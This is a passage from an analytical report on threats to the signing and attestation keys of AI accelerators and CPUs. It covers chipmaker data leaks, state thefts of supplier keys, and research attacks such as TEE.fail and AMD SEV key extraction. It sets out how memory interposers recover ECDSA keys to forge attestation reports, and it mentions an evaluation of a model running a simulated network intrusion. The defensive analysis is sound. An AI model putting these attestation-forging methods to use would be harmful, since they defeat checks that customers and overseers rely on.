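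None of these attacks affected GPU security, because a GPU's own checks do not use driver certificates. But the case shows that NVIDIA had left some private signing keys, though only for expired certificates, where intruders could copy them.

### Whether the thieves had a GPU signing key

The group first demanded that NVIDIA issue firmware for the RTX 30 series without the mining limiter, which suggests that the group did not have NVIDIA's key for signing that firmware. With the key, the group could have signed the firmware itself and sold it to miners.

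Later work by hobbyists also suggests that no such key became public. Some graphics-card owners want to modify the video BIOS, the firmware stored on the card, to raise limits on power or fan speed. NVIDIA's signature checks prevented this for about a decade, until two people independently released tools to bypass them in August 2023. According to TechPowerUp, the tools could install modified firmware only on cards up to the RTX 20 series. On newer cards, including the RTX 4090, they could install firmware made for another manufacturer's card, but only if NVIDIA had signed it. Anyone with the signing key for the newer cards could have installed modified firmware on those cards without a bypass.

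Both arguments concern consumer cards. NVIDIA may use different keys for its data-centre GPUs, and Lapsus$ may have withheld some files. But the group said it had administrator access for about a week, which would probably have been long enough to copy a key stored as carelessly as MSI's were. If so, NVIDIA probably kept its GPU signing keys somewhere harder to reach than its source code.

### AMD, Intel and Samsung

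Like NVIDIA, AMD and Intel have lost confidential files. AMD said in March 2020 that someone had stolen test files for some of its current and future graphics products, but that it did not consider the files central to the products' security. In August of that year, about 20 gigabytes of confidential Intel documents appeared online. Intel believed that someone with authorised access to its portal for customers and partners had downloaded and shared them. The Alder Lake leak of 2022 also exposed Intel's source code through another company.

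In March 2022, Lapsus$ published files from Samsung, which designs chips as well as phones. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes the files as 190 gigabytes of source code, while HotHardware gives the size as 204 gigabytes.

A chip designer has to share documents and code with many companies that build products around its chips. Two of the three leaks involving AMD and Intel came, or appear to have come, through this kind of sharing. Strengthening the designer's own network does not protect the copies that its partners hold.

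### The claims against NVIDIA in 2026

On 18 November 2026 a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added NVIDIA to the website where it names its victims. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang*, the entry had NVIDIA's logo, a contact address for negotiations, a countdown of about ten days and the words "DATA INFO – SOON". It contained no files and did not identify what the group had taken.

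NVIDIA said it was investigating an incident that might have affected a third-party partner (Gulf News, *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown*, 2026). A spokesperson told The Register, "We have found no indication that Nvidia systems or networks were affected" (TechRadar, *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach*, 2026).

Researchers have accused The Gentlemen of exaggerating attacks, attributing data to the wrong victims and reusing data stolen earlier. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, expected the NVIDIA leak to be small or wrongly attributed.

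The group published its first samples a day after the listing. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) describes them as screenshots of engineering documents with NVIDIA's branding and specifications for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. No independent expert had confirmed they were genuine. The deadline of 28 November passed, apparently without payment, and the group then posted more samples.

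On 3 December another ransomware group, INC Ransom, claimed to have stolen about 650 gigabytes from NVIDIA and gave the company 21 days to respond. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* lists the alleged contents, from projects dated 2019 to 2026. They include design files, parts lists, drivers, plans for Vera Rubin and documents about joint projects with Oracle and Meta. The list also mentions firmware and debugging material for three parts of a server:

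| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| BIOS | Starts the server and loads its operating system |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets an administrator control the server remotely, even when its main processor is off |
| Complex programmable logic device (CPLD) | Carries out simple control tasks on the circuit board, such as switching on power in the right order |

INC Ransom published 25 screenshots. Rasa Jurgutytė, a Cybernews researcher who examined the post, saw component lists, manufacturing information and what appeared to be data centre layouts. Some pages had an "NVIDIA Confidential" watermark. The screenshots also referred to Ingrasys, one of NVIDIA's suppliers.

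The mention of Ingrasys makes a supplier a plausible source. A company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs would need parts lists, board firmware and assembly instructions, some of them under NVIDIA's watermark. The material would also fit NVIDIA's earlier statement about a third-party partner. But NVIDIA has not named the partner, and the documents could have come from NVIDIA or another supplier.

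INC Ransom insists that its intrusion is new and unrelated to earlier incidents. The Register could not tell whether the group had the same files as The Gentlemen or different ones. Both groups claim to have engineering documents and Vera Rubin material, but neither had released enough by 4 December for a proper comparison.

Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026) reported on 4 December that NVIDIA had not yet commented on INC Ransom's claim. NVIDIA had said in November that its systems showed no sign of compromise, but that statement was about The Gentlemen. TechRadar's 4 December summary repeats it, which could give the impression that NVIDIA had responded to INC Ransom's claim.

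INC Ransom's list does not mention GPU signing keys, device identity keys or the design of a security block. If the board firmware is genuine, the main worry is that its signing keys may have been stored with it, as happened at MSI. An attacker who took over a server's management controller would have much the same control over the machine as a dishonest cloud operator. The debugging material could be more serious if it included a credential for unlocking a GPU, but nothing published so far suggests it does.

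The provisioning authorities for NVIDIA's switch trays are in factories. If those for its GPUs are too, an intruder who reached one by breaking into a supplier could do more harm than someone who copied every design file at NVIDIA's headquarters. Neither group has claimed to have reached a provisioning authority.

### Why a known design should still be safe

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers now apply this principle to most security systems. Many people need to know a system's design, which is hard to change after a leak, whereas a key is small and usually replaceable. Intel relied on the same idea in its response to the Alder Lake leak.

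By this standard, a thief who has the complete plans of an H100 but none of its keys should gain nothing.

The principle describes how a good design should behave, but a real design may contain mistakes. Without the source code, an attacker has to extract the program from a chip and work out what each part does before looking for errors. With the source code, the attacker can skip most of those first two steps. The engineers may even have noted in comments and internal documents which parts gave them trouble.

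Suppose outsiders need 18 months to reconstruct a boot ROM's code and another six to find a flaw in it. A thief who has the source code from the chip's launch finds the flaw after six months instead of 24. If the chips stay in use for five years, the thief can exploit it for four and a half years rather than three. The source code doesn't help the thief if the ROM has no useful flaw.

The value of stolen material therefore depends partly on whether the maker can correct the mistakes it reveals:

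| Stolen material | How it could help an attacker | Can the maker correct existing chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver source code | Find flaws in the software that controls the GPU | Yes, with a new driver |
| Source code of updatable firmware | Find flaws in later security checks | Yes, if the owner installs the update and cannot go back |
| Boot ROM source code | Find flaws in the first security check | No, though later firmware can sometimes reduce the damage |
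| Circuit description of the security block | Locate secrets and plan physical attacks | No |
| Secret values written into the design | Use the secrets directly | No |

The last row is an exception to Kerckhoffs's principle because the design in that case contains a key. Recent NVIDIA GPUs decrypt some of their firmware, so they must have a decryption key, but NVIDIA has not disclosed where the key comes from. If NVIDIA put the same key into the circuit design of every chip in a generation, a thief with the design files could read all the firmware encrypted for that generation, but still could not sign new firmware.

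A secret theft is also worse than a public leak, because the thief can search the code for mistakes while the maker has no new reason to check it. After a leak, the maker knows what attackers can read and can search the same code before it finishes the next generation.

### What happened after designs leaked

The mining limiter is the clearest case where stolen source code appears to have led directly to a break. If SemiAnalysis is right, Lapsus$ only had to remove the limiter from the driver's code and rebuild the driver. This is weak evidence about how a signature check in a boot ROM would fare, because the limiter depended on software that owners ran on their own computers. They could remove it once they knew how, and the thief did not need to find a mistake in any cryptography.

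Outsiders had also learned a good deal about Falcon before the theft. The Nintendo Switch has an NVIDIA chip that uses a Falcon processor to derive one of the console's secret keys. In November 2021, three months before Lapsus$ announced its break-in, the console researcher hexkyz (2021) explained how a group had reverse engineered the console's boot software and extracted the Falcon processor's firmware for analysis. The group built on the work of volunteers who write an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs and had already worked out much of how Falcon operates.

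The same chip had a more serious flaw. In 2018 hackers published a way to take control of its boot ROM, which NVIDIA could not correct in consoles already sold. They found the flaw by studying the chip and did not need leaked NVIDIA source code, so the secrecy of the design had given the Switch only limited protection.

It is less clear whether the leak contributed to the video BIOS tools of 2023. They appeared about a year and a half after Lapsus$ published its files, long enough for someone to have studied them. But neither TechPowerUp nor Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* connects the tools to the stolen files, and hobbyists had wanted to defeat the signature checks long before the theft. The tools also failed to get modified firmware past those checks on RTX 30 and RTX 40 cards. If the leak had exposed an easy flaw in them, the tools' developers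 would have had good reason to use it.

In the Alder Lake leak, the known damage came from the private keys among the files rather than from Intel's source code.

These cases suggest that a leaked design is much less dangerous than a leaked key. The stolen driver certificates worked immediately for anyone who downloaded them. The driver source code helped most against a restriction that was already poorly protected, and in the four and a half years since, no one has publicly linked it to a break of an NVIDIA boot ROM.

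The record is less reassuring about a government with stolen designs. Hobbyists publish their discoveries and criminals try to sell theirs, so outsiders eventually hear about many of them. An intelligence service that found a boot ROM flaw in a stolen H100 design would keep it secret and could use it for years against chips that NVIDIA could not repair.

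## Thefts of keys from manufacturers by state services

Intelligence services have also targeted keys directly. In four known cases, attackers linked to governments obtained a supplier's secrets and used, or could have used, them against people who relied on that supplier. The suppliers were a maker of login tokens, a maker of SIM cards, two makers of computer components and a cloud company, none of which made AI accelerators. The attackers targeted these suppliers mainly to reach someone else, though governments also steal chip designs to help their own industries.

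### RSA's tokens and the attack on Lockheed Martin

SecurID, a product of the American company RSA, adds a second check to a password. An employee carries a small token that shows a new code about once a minute. The token calculates the code from the time and a secret number stored inside it, and the employer's server does the same calculation with its own copy of the secret. Anyone who has the secret can calculate the codes too, but to log in they would normally also need to know whose token it is and its PIN.

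On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that attackers had taken information about SecurID from its systems. According to Finextra (2011), RSA was at first confident that the information would not allow a successful direct attack on any customer. On 2 June RSA confirmed that someone had used the information to try to break into Lockheed Martin, a large US arms manufacturer. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack.

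RSA did not say exactly what it had lost, and other accounts differ. General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, mentioned both a compromised algorithm and "stolen certificates" in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012). Breaking Defense (2012) reported that he also told senators the thieves had taken some of RSA's "underlying software". The Cyber Safety Review Board says in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that they stole the secret keys that generate the codes. This account fits the response best, because new tokens would contain new secrets but would not repair a broken algorithm.

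Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports that Lockheed was replacing 45,000 SecurID tokens. Dark Reading also reported that Lockheed cut off remote access for its employees and told all 133,000 to reset their passwords, that the theft cost RSA's parent company, EMC, $66 million, and that RSA offered new tokens to about a third of its customers. Cyber Command had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced.

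It is unclear how many attacks followed. In October 2011 RSA's chairman told Congress that he knew of only one, and that the target had reported that it failed (Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony*). Five months later, Alexander wrote that intruders had used the stolen material to breach some users outside the Defense Department. Alexander may have learned of further attacks by then. RSA also had a commercial reason to prefer the lower count.

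RSA blamed a "nation state", according to Dark Reading. Alexander attributed the theft to China when a senator asked him for an unclassified example of a Chinese attack, although he named no country in his written account of it. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Google later linked the group behind the RSA theft to the one that attacked Microsoft in 2023. The attribution to China is therefore fairly strong, but most of the evidence for it is not public.

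The nearest equivalent at an accelerator maker would be a factory database of device identity keys. But the maker has no need to keep the private keys, because a verifier needs only the public key to check a GPU's signature. A SecurID server, by contrast, can't check a code without a copy of the token's secret, so copies have to exist outside the token. Recovery would also be harder, because nobody can replace a key fused into a GPU, whereas Lockheed could post new tokens to its staff.

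### SIM keys on their way to phone companies

Gemalto was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, producing about 2 billion a year. The Intercept (2015) reported that a joint team from GCHQ and the NSA, the British and American signals intelligence agencies, had broken into Gemalto's network to steal encryption keys. The Intercept based its report on secret GCHQ documents from 2010 and 2011, which the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden had provided.

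Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company has a copy. The network uses the key to recognise the phone and encrypt its calls. Gemalto wrote the keys into the cards at its factories and sent each phone company a file of the copies. GCHQ tried to intercept such files in transit. According to one of its documents, many SIM makers sent the files by email or file transfer with weak encryption, and occasionally with none.

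The agency searched the email of people in the industry for technical terms associated with the keys. In one two-week trial in early 2010, it read the messages of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to phones in 10 countries. In another trial, it obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. An agency with these keys can intercept and record calls over the air and decrypt them without the phone company's help. It can also decrypt calls it recorded before it had the key, because a SIM card keeps the same key permanently.

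Gemalto learned of the operation from The Intercept's journalists. Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) accepted that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened" and linked it to two intrusions it had detected in the summer of 2010. But it denied a massive theft of keys. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and that it normally sent keys to customers through a secure system. It had never supplied four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including a Somali company that lost a reported 300,000 keys. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table, about 2 per cent, came from SIM suppliers.

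Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* reports that several security researchers told The Intercept that Gemalto was playing down the attack. Six days is a short time to investigate a five-year-old intrusion by two of the world's most capable agencies, but Gemalto's objections to the figures are specific. GCHQ said in a slide that it believed it had Gemalto's "entire network", but The Intercept's counts of stolen keys come from intercepted messages. The documents are strong evidence that the agencies stole SIM keys in bulk and weaker evidence that they took them from inside Gemalto.

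The documents are the best evidence of who was responsible in any of the four cases, because they come from one of the agencies involved. GCHQ said it did not comment on intelligence matters, and the NSA declined to comment.

Gemalto said the keys would expose calls only on 2G networks. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that the keys would be essential for spying on 3G and 4G calls, because the encryption on those networks is harder to break by other means.

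A GPU's identity key would be less useful to an eavesdropper than a SIM key, because it does not encrypt traffic and so should not help decrypt recordings of old sessions. But if a factory machine writes identity keys into GPUs, as Gemalto's machines wrote keys into SIM cards, someone could copy the keys before they reached the chips.

Ordinary precautions helped even against GCHQ. Its automated interception produced nothing from Pakistani networks, which were priority targets, and the agency suspected that the networks had begun to transfer keys more securely. Gemalto later confirmed that it had used its secure system with Pakistani phone companies. However, the system protected the files only from automated interception, and GCHQ already had a store of keys from two of those companies.

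### The Realtek and JMicron signatures on Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. It hid on Windows computers by installing drivers that appeared to come from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, because they were signed with Realtek's private key. A related driver had a valid signature from JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company.

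The timeline in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), by researchers at the security company Symantec, dates the first driver with Realtek's signature to January 2010. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the Stuxnet worm in June. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, but this did not stop the attackers, because they had also stolen a key from JMicron. The security company ESET identified a driver with JMicron's signature the next day.

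No one has publicly explained how the keys were stolen. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so the Symantec researchers suggested that someone might have entered the buildings. Malware on the companies' computers could also have copied the keys. Journalists citing officials have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and most experts accept this, though neither government has confirmed it. Even if the attribution is right, it does not establish who stole the keys, since the makers of Stuxnet could have bought them.

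These were driver-signing keys, like the ones Lapsus$ later stole from NVIDIA, and had no role in any chip's root of trust. A Windows computer can check whether a certificate authority has revoked a driver certificate, but a boot ROM that checks firmware against a fused hash usually has no comparable way to receive revocations.

### Forged Microsoft logins

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system gives their browser a signed token, which the mail service accepts as proof that they have logged in. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails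 from the State Department alone.

The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed doing so. The company was still replacing its consumer keys by hand in 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that a key in use had become too old.

The mail service accepted a consumer key for access to government mail, which it should have rejected, because Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list without adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. NVIDIA's practice of giving products separate certificate authorities could fail in the same way, because it limits the damage from a stolen key only if each verifier rejects certificates meant for other products.

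The theft remains unexplained, and the Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer that could break the cryptography and an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it. In September 2023 it said the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Two months later it told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024.

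Microsoft suspects that the theft is connected to a 2021 intrusion, in which Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through the compromised computer of an engineer from a company Microsoft had acquired. If the group took the key then, it had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft has produced no specific evidence of this, and the Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. A company in this position can replace the stolen key, but it cannot be certain that the replacement is any safer.

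The attribution is strong. Microsoft describes Storm-0558 as a China-based espionage group, and the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) consider the campaign consistent with a sophisticated state group.

The key stolen from Microsoft resembles the one that signs results from NVIDIA's verification service, since both sign the result of a check that someone else relies on. Microsoft ran the mail servers that accepted its key, so it could invalidate the key within days of the first warning. The group almost immediately began phishing the same targets, which suggests that it had lost its access. NVIDIA could probably replace its verification service's key about as quickly, but not a firmware-signing key that GPUs in other companies' data centres already accept.

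### Who noticed

In the RSA, Gemalto and Microsoft cases, one supplier held secrets that protected very many customers. RSA had about 40 million tokens in use, and Microsoft's key could open almost any account on its online mail service. This concentration made the suppliers worth attacking even for an attacker interested in only a few of their customers. NVIDIA's signing and certificate keys are concentrated in the same way.

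The attackers also used the stolen material discreetly. Drivers with Realtek's signature circulated for about five months before VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet, and Storm-0558 read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. RSA discovered its own breach while it was still in progress, which is unusual. Coviello cites a Verizon study in which victims learned of 86 per cent of breaches from outsiders. Journalists told Gemalto about its breach, and the State Department told Microsoft.

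The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had written its own rule for spotting unusual access to mail. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. A customer who received a forged GPU report would have less information with which to detect the forgery.

These cases became public because someone caught the attackers or leaked their documents. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, so the lack of a known case at an accelerator maker is only weak evidence that none has happened. However, nobody has shown that any of the stolen keys came from an HSM or an offline certificate authority, where an accelerator maker should keep its most important keys. If the attributions are right, the cases also involve only a few governments, with China behind two of them and the United States taking part in the other two.

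### How capable the thief would have to be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report on the theft of AI models, sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The tiers apply equally well to the theft of keys. Each tier describes the resources behind one operation, so a powerful intelligence service can also carry out a low-tier attack.

| Tier | Type of operation | Comparable effort | Budget, up to |
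|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One or a few amateurs for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals for several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists for a year, with state support | $10 million |
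| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 experts for years, with state support | $1 billion |

RAND did not classify these four thefts, so these placements are judgements. The operation against Gemalto fits OC4, because it relied on a government's ability to intercept email around the world. The RSA theft probably falls between OC3 and OC4. Stuxnet as a whole looks like OC5, but ten professionals might have been able to steal the two certificates. Storm-0558's theft was probably an OC4 operation, though this is uncertain because nobody knows how the group got the key.

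None of these thefts clearly needed the resources of OC5, so stealing a licence key may cost less than the $50 million assumed in the earlier comparison with chip tampering. If an OC4 operation could steal the key for $10 million, and tampering still cost $5,000 per chip, theft would be cheaper for any fleet above 2,000 chips rather than 10,000. Strong protection for the key could raise the cost again, but it would also make bribing or recruiting an employee more attractive.

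AI may lower the skill that such a theft requires. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so its success rate against a well-defended chipmaker could be much lower. Even full control of a company's network does not let an attacker copy a key out of a properly designed HSM. AI is therefore more likely to help a small group do the work of an OC3 team than to give it the advantages that distinguish OC4, such as access to intercepted communications and government protection.

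## Experiments with extracted and forged keys

Since 2019, researchers have extracted secret keys from several generations of AMD and Intel processors and shown that an attacker could use them to forge attestation reports. Google researchers have also made AMD processors run code that AMD had never signed. All of these teams worked on machines they controlled and did not break into a chipmaker, so their results show what a thief could do with a key but provide little evidence of how likely a theft from a chipmaker is.

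### Recovering an Intel key from memory traffic

The experiment closest to the hospital example is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed in October 2025. It attacked Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine.

All three encrypt the data they keep in memory, but that data still has to travel between the processor and the memory modules. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, lets other equipment record this traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built one for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than $1,000. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such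 a setup at about $170,000.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A dishonest cloud operator has both. An intruder would have to get into the building, but one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), which says the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, says it takes about 15 minutes. Neither source specifies which steps its figure includes.

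The interposer records only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore recognise a value that has appeared before, even without being able to decrypt it directly. Intel's early version of SGX avoided this weakness by randomising the encryption, which was practical because it protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers have to protect a terabyte or more, and randomising the encryption of that much memory would slow them down considerably.

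Recognising repeated values was enough to recover a signing key. Intel's processors sign with ECDSA, a common signature scheme that uses a new secret number, *k*, for every signature. To calculate with *k*, the processor breaks it into small pieces and looks up a table entry for each piece. The researchers matched the encrypted entries that the processor read with those it had written earlier, which revealed *k*. The private key then follows from the formula

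private key = (s × k − h) / r

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed large number. Anyone who has the message and its signature can get every value on the right except *k*, so the researchers had to observe only one signing operation.

The researchers recovered the processor's certification key, which certifies attestation keys in Intel's design. The machine had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's service rated it "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. The researchers then certified their own attestation keys and used them to sign reports for machines with no protection. Goodin notes that even a processor from another maker could present such a report. According to the Ritual essay, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received the highest rating. The rating describes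 the state of the processor, so a customer who did not also compare the measurements with expected values would have missed the forgery.

A thief with one GPU's device identity key would be in the same position. The published design of NVIDIA's GPUs implies this, and TEE.fail confirms the equivalent for Intel's CPUs by experiment.

The researchers also tested services that rely on these reports, using copies separate from the live networks. BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator with a forged report could join it, read confidential transactions and trade ahead of them. Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential with one master key shared among its machines. The researchers obtained this master key without forging anything, by using a key they extracted directly from Secret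 Network's protected program, so better protection for Intel's own signing programs would not have prevented the attack.

On an AMD Zen 5 server, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while the library ran inside a confidential virtual machine. This defeated a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. But TEE.fail does not report extracting AMD's attestation key, so it demonstrated forged CPU attestation only for Intel.

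### A GPU report from another computer

The most important result for accelerators came from a test of dstack, a toolkit for running applications in confidential virtual machines. The researchers set up two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation even though their workloads ran without any protection.

The researchers presented a report from a genuine GPU in a different computer, and the verifier accepted it. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU, and according to a statement that Goodin quotes, they did not need to own a GPU.

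This works because the GPU's report is not bound to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can presumably forward the verifier's random number to a protected GPU elsewhere and return the signed answer. Normally the CPU's attestation prevents this by showing that the virtual machine runs genuine software, which would request a report only from its own GPU. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report removes that assurance, so one key from one Intel server was enough to defeat the GPU check as well.

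NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. The point about physical controls is reasonable, since the attack requires physical access to the server, but the appeal to TDX is much weaker because the researchers had broken TDX. NVIDIA also promised further details once the research was published.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that the company's products are not designed to protect against physical attacks of this type. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that protecting memory fully would add significantly to the cost of running a server. Intel also told the researchers that it could not correct the encryption with an update, so current processors will keep the weakness. To counter the extracted key, Intel updated its revocation list in November 2025 so that verifiers with the new list would reject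 forged reports from a bot the researchers had released. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, also because physical attacks are out of scope.

Customers could easily have expected more protection. Goodin found that NVIDIA had advertised protection even from "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations had made similarly broad claims. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, pointed out that customers cannot check whether a server is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement.

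NVIDIA does not appear to have announced any change to the binding since. In August 2026 Asad and Grunseid still described a verifier that checks Intel's report together with a separate one from the Blackwell GPU. Intel collects the two sets of evidence independently, and according to its documentation the server with the GPU can be local or remote. Kostal (2026), in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, proposed a standard that covers only virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A verifier would combine the evidence and confirm that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs belong together before a customer releases any secrets. The proposal was a draft due to expire in November 2026.

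A better binding would force an attacker with a forged CPU identity to supply a real GPU, which would make the fraud more expensive. But the attacker could still copy the hospital's records before they reached the GPU.

The researchers instead suggest checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from a list of approved CPUs. Some blockchain services have begun to do so. Secret Network, for instance, now allows only known machines.

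### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that several of the same researchers had disclosed a month earlier. WireTap also cost less than $1,000 but worked only on older DDR4 memory. WireTap recovered an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual essay. The researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received its master secret.

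A separate team developed Battering RAM, which also uses a cheap DDR4 interposer but interferes with memory instead of just recording it. The device makes two addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong one. An earlier attack, BadRAM, did this by making a memory module report twice its real size, and processors now check for that when they start. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), Battering RAM evades the check because it changes the addresses only after the machine is running.

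| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records traffic |
| Systems attacked | SGX | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Intel signing key and forged reports | Access to protected memory | Intel certification key and forged reports |

An attacker who wants to forge reports from one Intel processor can buy a server and $1,000 of equipment, so they would have little reason to break into Intel for that processor's key. Intel's own secrets would be valuable because they could provide many identities, allowing the attacker to switch to another each time Intel revoked one.

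A government might obtain such keys without a break-in. The Ritual essay argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every CPU they ship and that a legal order could force them to hand over the keys of particular machines. The essay calls this argument speculative, but it is consistent with CENSUS's reading of Intel's design, in which Intel could compute a processor's certification key from the secret it keeps. The government would also have to compel the cloud operator to cooperate, because the keys alone would not give it access to the customer's traffic.

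### Three extractions from AMD's security processor

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the security processor in AMD's server chips, and each time the cause was different. Shen and Qin summarise the two earlier attacks and describe their own.

In 2019 Robert Buhren and colleagues attacked SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. At the time, each chip signed its reports with one fixed key. An attacker could install an old version of the firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign reports that falsely listed the newest version. AMD could not fix this with an update, because an update would not change the key.

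AMD responded by making the key depend on the firmware's version, starting with Milan, its third generation of EPYC server processors. In simplified form, the chip calculates a separate secret for each version number *n*, from 0 to 255, by hashing its fused root secret repeatedly:

secret for version n = H applied (255 − n) times to the root secret

Each hash moves one version down. Someone with the secret for version 10 can calculate the secrets for versions 9 and below but not the one for version 11. A flaw in old firmware should therefore expose only old keys, and a customer can reject reports signed with those. This protection depends on the root secret, which is the same as the secret for version 255.

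In 2021 Buhren and another group of colleagues obtained that root secret. They disturbed the processor's supply voltage at the right moment so that it skipped a signature check and ran their own firmware, which they labelled with the highest possible version number. The method worked on the first three generations of AMD's Zen processors. It normally required opening the server, so AMD could treat it as an attack that SEV-SNP was not meant to resist.

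Shen and Qin's attack combines two flaws and requires no physical access. They tested it on an EPYC 7413 server, where they needed full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware in its flash memory. An administrator can often replace this firmware remotely through the server's management controller.

The first flaw is in Milan's boot ROM. AMD distributed some firmware in encrypted form, and the ROM checked the signature on the encrypted file rather than on the decrypted program. Someone who could change the decryption key could therefore change the program while AMD's signature remained valid. Every Milan chip uses the same key to protect this process, so extracting it from one exposes them all. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. It then stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number, so an attacker who reverted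 to the old firmware would get only old keys.

The second flaw defeated that remedy. Milan prevents later firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this to recover the root secret. One made the chip accept firmware signed with their own key, and the other deduced the secret from how the keys derived from it changed. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

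The attack first has to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed, so AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary. However, AMD cannot remove the flaw from chips already sold, and Milan cannot block a return to the old firmware. AMD had relied on the version-based keys to make the flaw harmless, and it did not explain in its reply how they still could. A customer who rents a Milan server can no longer rely on an attestation report to rule out a dishonest operator. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors do not have the boot ROM flaw, because they also check a hash of the decrypted program.

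On Milan, the firmware-encryption key let an attacker read the firmware and also run new code without the signing key. For NVIDIA's encrypted firmware, the danger from a stolen encryption key depends on whether the company's signatures cover the encrypted file or the program inside it.

To make the keys safer, Shen and Qin suggest deriving them from a hash of the firmware, as Gu and colleagues describe for the H100, instead of from a version number. That would have blocked the method that relied on firmware signed with the researchers' own key, but not the one that recovered the fused secret directly. A drawback is that AMD could no longer let new firmware produce valid reports for older versions.

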